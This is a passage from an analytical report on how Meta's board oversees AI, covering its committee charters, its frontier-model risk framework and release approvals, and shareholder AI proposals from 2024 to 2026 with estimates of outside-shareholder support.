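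On 12 June 2025, eleven days after the new charters took effect, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a team working on "superintelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta called the deal a "strategic partnership and investment", which closely matches the Risk & Strategy Committee's responsibility under its charter for assessing strategic partnerships. But the negotiations must have begun before the committee was properly at work, so if it reviewed the deal at all, it had very little time.

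The board's standing committee for strategy had existed for more than a year when the board approved the Class C share plan, but Songhurst worked on the plan as a member of the special committee. The board tends to handle its largest strategic decisions outside its strategy committee.

### Catastrophic misuse of a frontier model

The third case is a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company updated on 7 April 2026, covers this danger, catastrophic cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. It applies to Meta's most capable general-purpose models.

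Meta's staff first test a model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, then assign it one of three risk levels:

- Moderate or lower: the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has defined, and Meta may release it.
- High: releasing the model could substantially contribute to such a scenario. Meta may release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
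- Critical: merely continuing to develop the model could contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it could make an otherwise impossible attack possible and Meta cannot prevent this in the planned setting. Development may continue only if the risk is acceptable.

Just before release, the same officials review the remaining risk. One passage lets either of them approve the model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

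The framework mentions the board once, in a sentence about its oversight of "product and regulatory compliance", and names no committee. Directors do not approve the risk level, the release or changes to the framework, and nobody has to send them the test results. The previous version was vaguer. It left release decisions to "a leadership team" and gave the board no role in its account of governance (Meta, 2025). The update is an improvement because it names the people responsible, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) calls it "more rigorous", but it did very little to involve the directors.

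Audit & Privacy is almost certainly the committee responsible. Its charter covers generative AI and cybersecurity under the heading "Product and Regulatory Compliance." A California law that took effect in January 2026 strengthens the inference, because it requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A serious breach of Meta's framework could therefore break the law, and the committee oversees regulatory compliance. Delaware courts can hold directors liable for this kind of failure. Risk & Strategy could also discuss a dangerous model when weighing growth against risk, but it isn't required to.

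In July 2026 a model called Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high-risk level in tests without safeguards, according to the evaluation report by Meta (2026). The company judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model. In October it released what Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as its most capable models yet, built to carry out tasks as personal and professional agents. Managers may have briefed Killefer's committee before either release, and sensible managers would have, but the framework did not require it.

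Directors also have no guaranteed way of hearing from worried staff. Meta is developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive even a report that he had ignored a dangerous test result. Audit & Privacy oversees a separate procedure for complaints about accounting, securities law and violations of the employee code of conduct. A safety complaint might fit under the code of conduct. Anyone can also write to the board anonymously by post. The board has asked staff to filter out product complaints, although any non-management director can ask to see them.

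## Shareholder proposals on AI and the board's answers

US securities rules let shareholders question Meta's board about AI publicly by putting a short proposal in the proxy statement for a vote. The board prints its reply below the proposal. Most proposals are worded as requests, so the board could lawfully ignore one even if it passed.

No AI proposal at Meta passed between 2024 and 2026. The first, on misinformation, probably won a majority of the votes of shareholders other than Zuckerberg. Two later proposals on training data each won about a third of those votes.

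### Misinformation and targeted advertising in 2024

Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led the misinformation proposal. An individual investor and Open MIC, which acted for two foundations, co-filed it. They asked the board for a yearly report on the risks to Meta and the public from misinformation that generative AI creates or spreads on Meta's services. The report would include what Meta would do about those risks and how it would measure success. Fortune (2024) reported that Arjuna led three such proposals at technology companies, and that the US securities regulator had stopped companies such as Apple from keeping AI proposals off the ballot.

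Arjuna cited that year's elections in the United States, India and Mexico, Meta's record in earlier elections, and Meta's decision to break up its responsible AI team. Arjuna's best argument was that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, might not cover content written by Meta's own AI.

In its reply, the board described a fact-checking network of more than 90 partners, watermarks on images made with Meta's AI, and plans to label AI images made with other companies' tools. It gave no estimate of how much AI misinformation was on the platforms or how well these measures worked. In January 2025, less than nine months after the reply, Meta ended the fact-checking program in the United States. Meta would have had to explain in a yearly report what replaced the program.

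The board said it oversaw AI risks "both directly and through its committees", without naming one. It could have named the Privacy Committee, because the risk table in the same proxy statement assigned AI to that committee.

Mercy Investment Services, which invests for a Catholic religious order, and NEI Investments, a Canadian fund manager, brought the other AI proposal that year. They wanted an independent assessment of how the AI behind Meta's targeted advertising affects human rights. They argued that these systems can discriminate, and that Meta already collected much of the necessary data for EU regulators. The board replied that a company-wide human rights assessment in 2022 and 2023 had covered targeted advertising as part of privacy, one of eight priority risks. That assessment was much broader, and probably shallower, than the one the investors wanted. This time Meta named the Audit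 & Risk Oversight Committee, because the board treated the subject as a human rights issue rather than an AI one. The proposal failed.

Shareholders voted on the misinformation proposal on 29 May 2024, according to Meta (2024). It won 16.73% of all votes, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Open MIC published two estimates of its support among independent shareholders, 53.6% in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* and 56.3% in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024).

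Both figures are plausible. Zuckerberg had about 3.45 billion votes at the time. If he cast them all against the proposal, most of the other votes supported it as long as the total for and against was no more than about 5.18 billion. That total was about 5.02 billion for the audit committee proposal in 2023 and about 4.95 billion for each AI proposal in 2026.

### Deepfakes and training data in 2025

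Meta (2025) listed two AI proposals for its meeting on 28 May 2025. One requested a report on the risks of deepfakes (realistic fake images or video, usually made with AI) in online child exploitation. The other requested a yearly report on Meta's use of data for AI. Both failed, and the second returned in 2026 with the same wording.

The data proposal won 9.93% of all votes, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. That would be about 32% of the outside vote if turnout and Zuckerberg's holding were the same as in 2026.

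### Training data again in 2026

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, brought Proposal 3 in 2026. The group asked Meta to report every year on the risks to its business and to the public from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in building and running its AI. The report would also cover what Meta does to reduce those risks and how it measures the results.

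The group argued that AI developers are running short of good data and may be tempted to use personal information, copyrighted works or business secrets that users type in. It said Meta's history of privacy violations made this especially worrying. Under "past abuses" it listed a €1.2 billion EU fine, an accusation by European consumer groups and a change to Meta's privacy policy. Only the fine was a regulator's finding against Meta, and it was for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, which had little to do with AI.

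The board answered that Meta already reviews the privacy risks of new products, including AI models, and explains its use of training data in its privacy policy and online Privacy Center. It also cited Meta's membership in industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Meta trains its models on public information, licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's chats with its AI.

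The board told shareholders where the data comes from, but they had asked for an assessment of the risks. It did not mention copyright, although authors have sued Meta for training AI on their books. It also did not discuss business secrets or give any measure of whether its risk reviews work. For Europe and the United Kingdom, it said Meta relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows a company to use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. It did not explain how Meta had weighed its reasons against those rights.

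Meta's assurance that it does not train on private messages between friends and family also has a large gap, because it does not cover messages that "the user or someone in the chat" shares with its AI. One person in a group chat can therefore make other people's messages available for training without their agreement.

A candid public assessment of copyright risk could help people who are suing Meta, a reasonable objection that the board did not raise. The proposal allowed Meta to leave out legally privileged material, but the company's lawyers might then have removed most of what investors wanted to know. Meta could still have published some information with much less legal risk, such as how many AI projects its reviewers changed or stopped.

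The board described its oversight more specifically than in 2024. It said the Audit & Privacy Committee meets regularly with management about AI, including the use of data, and is responsible for product compliance "including in regard to the development of AI". The committee's charter does not mention development, so the board evidently takes a broader view of the committee's role. That is reassuring, but shareholders could be more confident if the charter covered development. The board also cited the Risk & Strategy Committee's oversight of strategic risks, but did not say that the committee had looked at training data.

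### Chatbot conversations and advertising in 2026

Mercy Investment Services submitted another proposal in 2026, Proposal 11, joined by the Norwegian fund manager Storebrand and the American fund manager Dana Investment Advisors. In October 2025 Meta had announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements and other content they see. The investors urged the board to oversee and publish a data protection impact assessment of this practice, including how people can opt out.

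EU law requires this kind of assessment before a company uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The company describes the planned use, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. It does not normally have to publish the result.

The investors argued that people tell chatbots intimate things about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that children and teenagers may be especially vulnerable to advertising based on that information. They added that Meta gets about 97% of its revenue from advertising, so losing users' trust could damage its main business.

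The board replied that Meta had told users about the change and given them controls. People can adjust their ad preferences and feeds, choose between text and voice, and see a light when the microphone is on. Meta also says it does not use conversations about religion, health, sexual orientation, politics, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads. As the board describes it, this limit does not cover recommended posts and videos, which Meta also personalises from chats.

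The investors had already answered the point about controls in their proposal. They argued that changing ad preferences affects what a person sees but does not stop Meta from collecting the conversations, and that Meta offers no full opt-out. The board did not dispute this or name a full opt-out in its reply. Choosing text over voice, for instance, only changes the form in which Meta receives the conversation. The board also did not specifically address minors' chats.

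The board said Meta's internal review already assesses the privacy risks of new AI products. If that review was thorough, Meta had done much of the work the investors wanted and could have published a summary with little extra work. The main disagreement was over whether outsiders should be able to check the review. The board said the committee gets regular reports on generative AI, but did not say whether the directors examined this change before Meta announced it.

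### Data centres and executive pay

Proposal 9 in 2026 dealt with AI indirectly. The shareholder group As You Sow, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and others asked how Meta would meet its climate commitments as its AI data centres use more electricity. They said emissions from that electricity had risen 223% since 2019, and that a utility planned three new gas turbines near Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana.

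The board replied that Meta matched all its yearly electricity use with clean energy and had contracts for more than 30 gigawatts. Matching means buying as much clean power over a year as the company uses, so a data centre can still run on gas at a given moment. The board did not explain how Meta would reach the 2030 net-zero target investors had asked about. It assigned environmental strategy to the Audit & Privacy Committee and infrastructure to the full board.

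Proposal 10 was the only 2026 proposal addressed to the compensation committee. Proxy Impact, acting for several investors, asked the committee to report on whether Meta could link senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The board said the committee was best placed to design executive pay and already considered progress on "societal issues" when setting bonuses. The board did not say how much that progress counted, so shareholders cannot tell whether a bad year for child safety would reduce an executive's pay.

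The proposal won 3.4% of all votes and about 11% of the votes that management did not control. According to Proxy Impact, a 2024 proposal for a report on child safety won 59.1% of the votes that management did not control. Many investors who want more information about harm to children apparently do not want to tell the board how to set executive pay.

### How to estimate the outside vote

Meta does not publish voting results by share class. Investors asked it to start doing so in 2026, and the board replied that its disclosures were sufficient and that few similar companies publish them. Anyone who wants to know how ordinary shareholders voted therefore has to subtract Zuckerberg's votes from the total.

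According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Proposal 3 received 503,719,383 votes for and 4,446,931,952 against, or 10.2% support. On 1 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote in May, Zuckerberg held 341,823,978 Class B shares with ten votes each and 639,347 Class A shares with one vote each, for a total of 3,418,879,127 votes. Subtracting these from the votes against leaves about 1.03 billion, so support among other shareholders was 504 million out of 1.53 billion, or 32.9%.

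This calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. It leaves out abstentions and broker non-votes, which are shares that brokers could not vote on the proposal because the owners had given no instructions. The assumption is very safe. Even if every vote in favour and every abstention had been his, he would still have had about 2.9 billion other votes, and nearly all the Class B shares were present. It would be strange for him to split his votes.

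The table shows how much the answer depends on which votes are removed.

| Votes removed from those against | Proposal 3 (training data) | Proposal 11 (chatbots) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| All Class B votes present in May | 33.0% | 21.4% |
| Zuckerberg's votes, from his April holdings | 32.9% | 21.3% |
| Votes of the entities that signed the October consent | 28.1% | 18.2% |

The last row is too low because it uses the 315,826,951 Class B shares held by the entities that approved the Class C plan in October. Zuckerberg held about 26 million more in April, so the row wrongly counts about 260 million of his votes as outside opposition. Using his April holdings corrects this and gives the same results as *Meta AGM Results*, from a corporate governance newsletter.

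For Proposal 11, the starting figures are 327,510,658 votes for and 4,629,435,907 against. The same method gives the following results for the AI proposals whose totals are known, along with the proposal on executive pay:

| Year | Subject | Share of all votes | Estimated share of outside vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI misinformation | 16.7% | 54–56% |
| 2025 | Training data | 9.9% | about 32% |
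| 2026 | Training data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| 2026 | Chatbot conversations | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| 2026 | AI data centres and climate | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| 2026 | Executive pay and child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The drop after 2024 does not prove that investors became less worried about AI. The proposals had different subjects and sponsors, and 2024 was a major election year. A few large fund managers can also move these figures a lot. BlackRock and Fidelity last reported that together they could vote about 271 million Meta shares, equal to nearly 18% of the outside votes on Proposal 3. If both changed their votes, the result could look like a big shift in investor opinion.

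### Why no proposal can pass without Zuckerberg

Without Mark Zuckerberg's support, a proposal at the May 2026 meeting could have won at most 34% of the vote, even if every other share present had backed it. If every Meta shareholder had voted, the maximum would have been about 39%.

A proposal for a yearly vote on executive pay came close to that limit in 2026. It won about 87% of the outside vote but failed with 27% of the total.

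Zuckerberg's extra votes do not explain every defeat, though. If each share had carried one vote, Proposal 3 would have received only about 27% of the vote, because most other shareholders opposed it too and he would still have had a large block of shares. The 2024 misinformation proposal would have come close, with about 45%, but it would probably still have lost.

In 2024 a Canadian church pension fund proposed letting the lead independent director put items on the board's agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement. The board called the change unnecessary, and the proposal failed. By 2025 the governance guidelines gave the lead independent director that power. The proposal may have prompted the change, or the board may have decided on it for other reasons.

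Shareholders can also vote against the directors responsible for AI, but few did so in 2026. According to *Meta AGM Results*, Nancy Killefer won 91.3% of the outside vote and Charles Songhurst 97%. Peggy Alford, whose committee handles nominations and governance, won only 56.3%. John Elkann, a member of her committee, won 44.6% and kept his seat because of Zuckerberg's votes.
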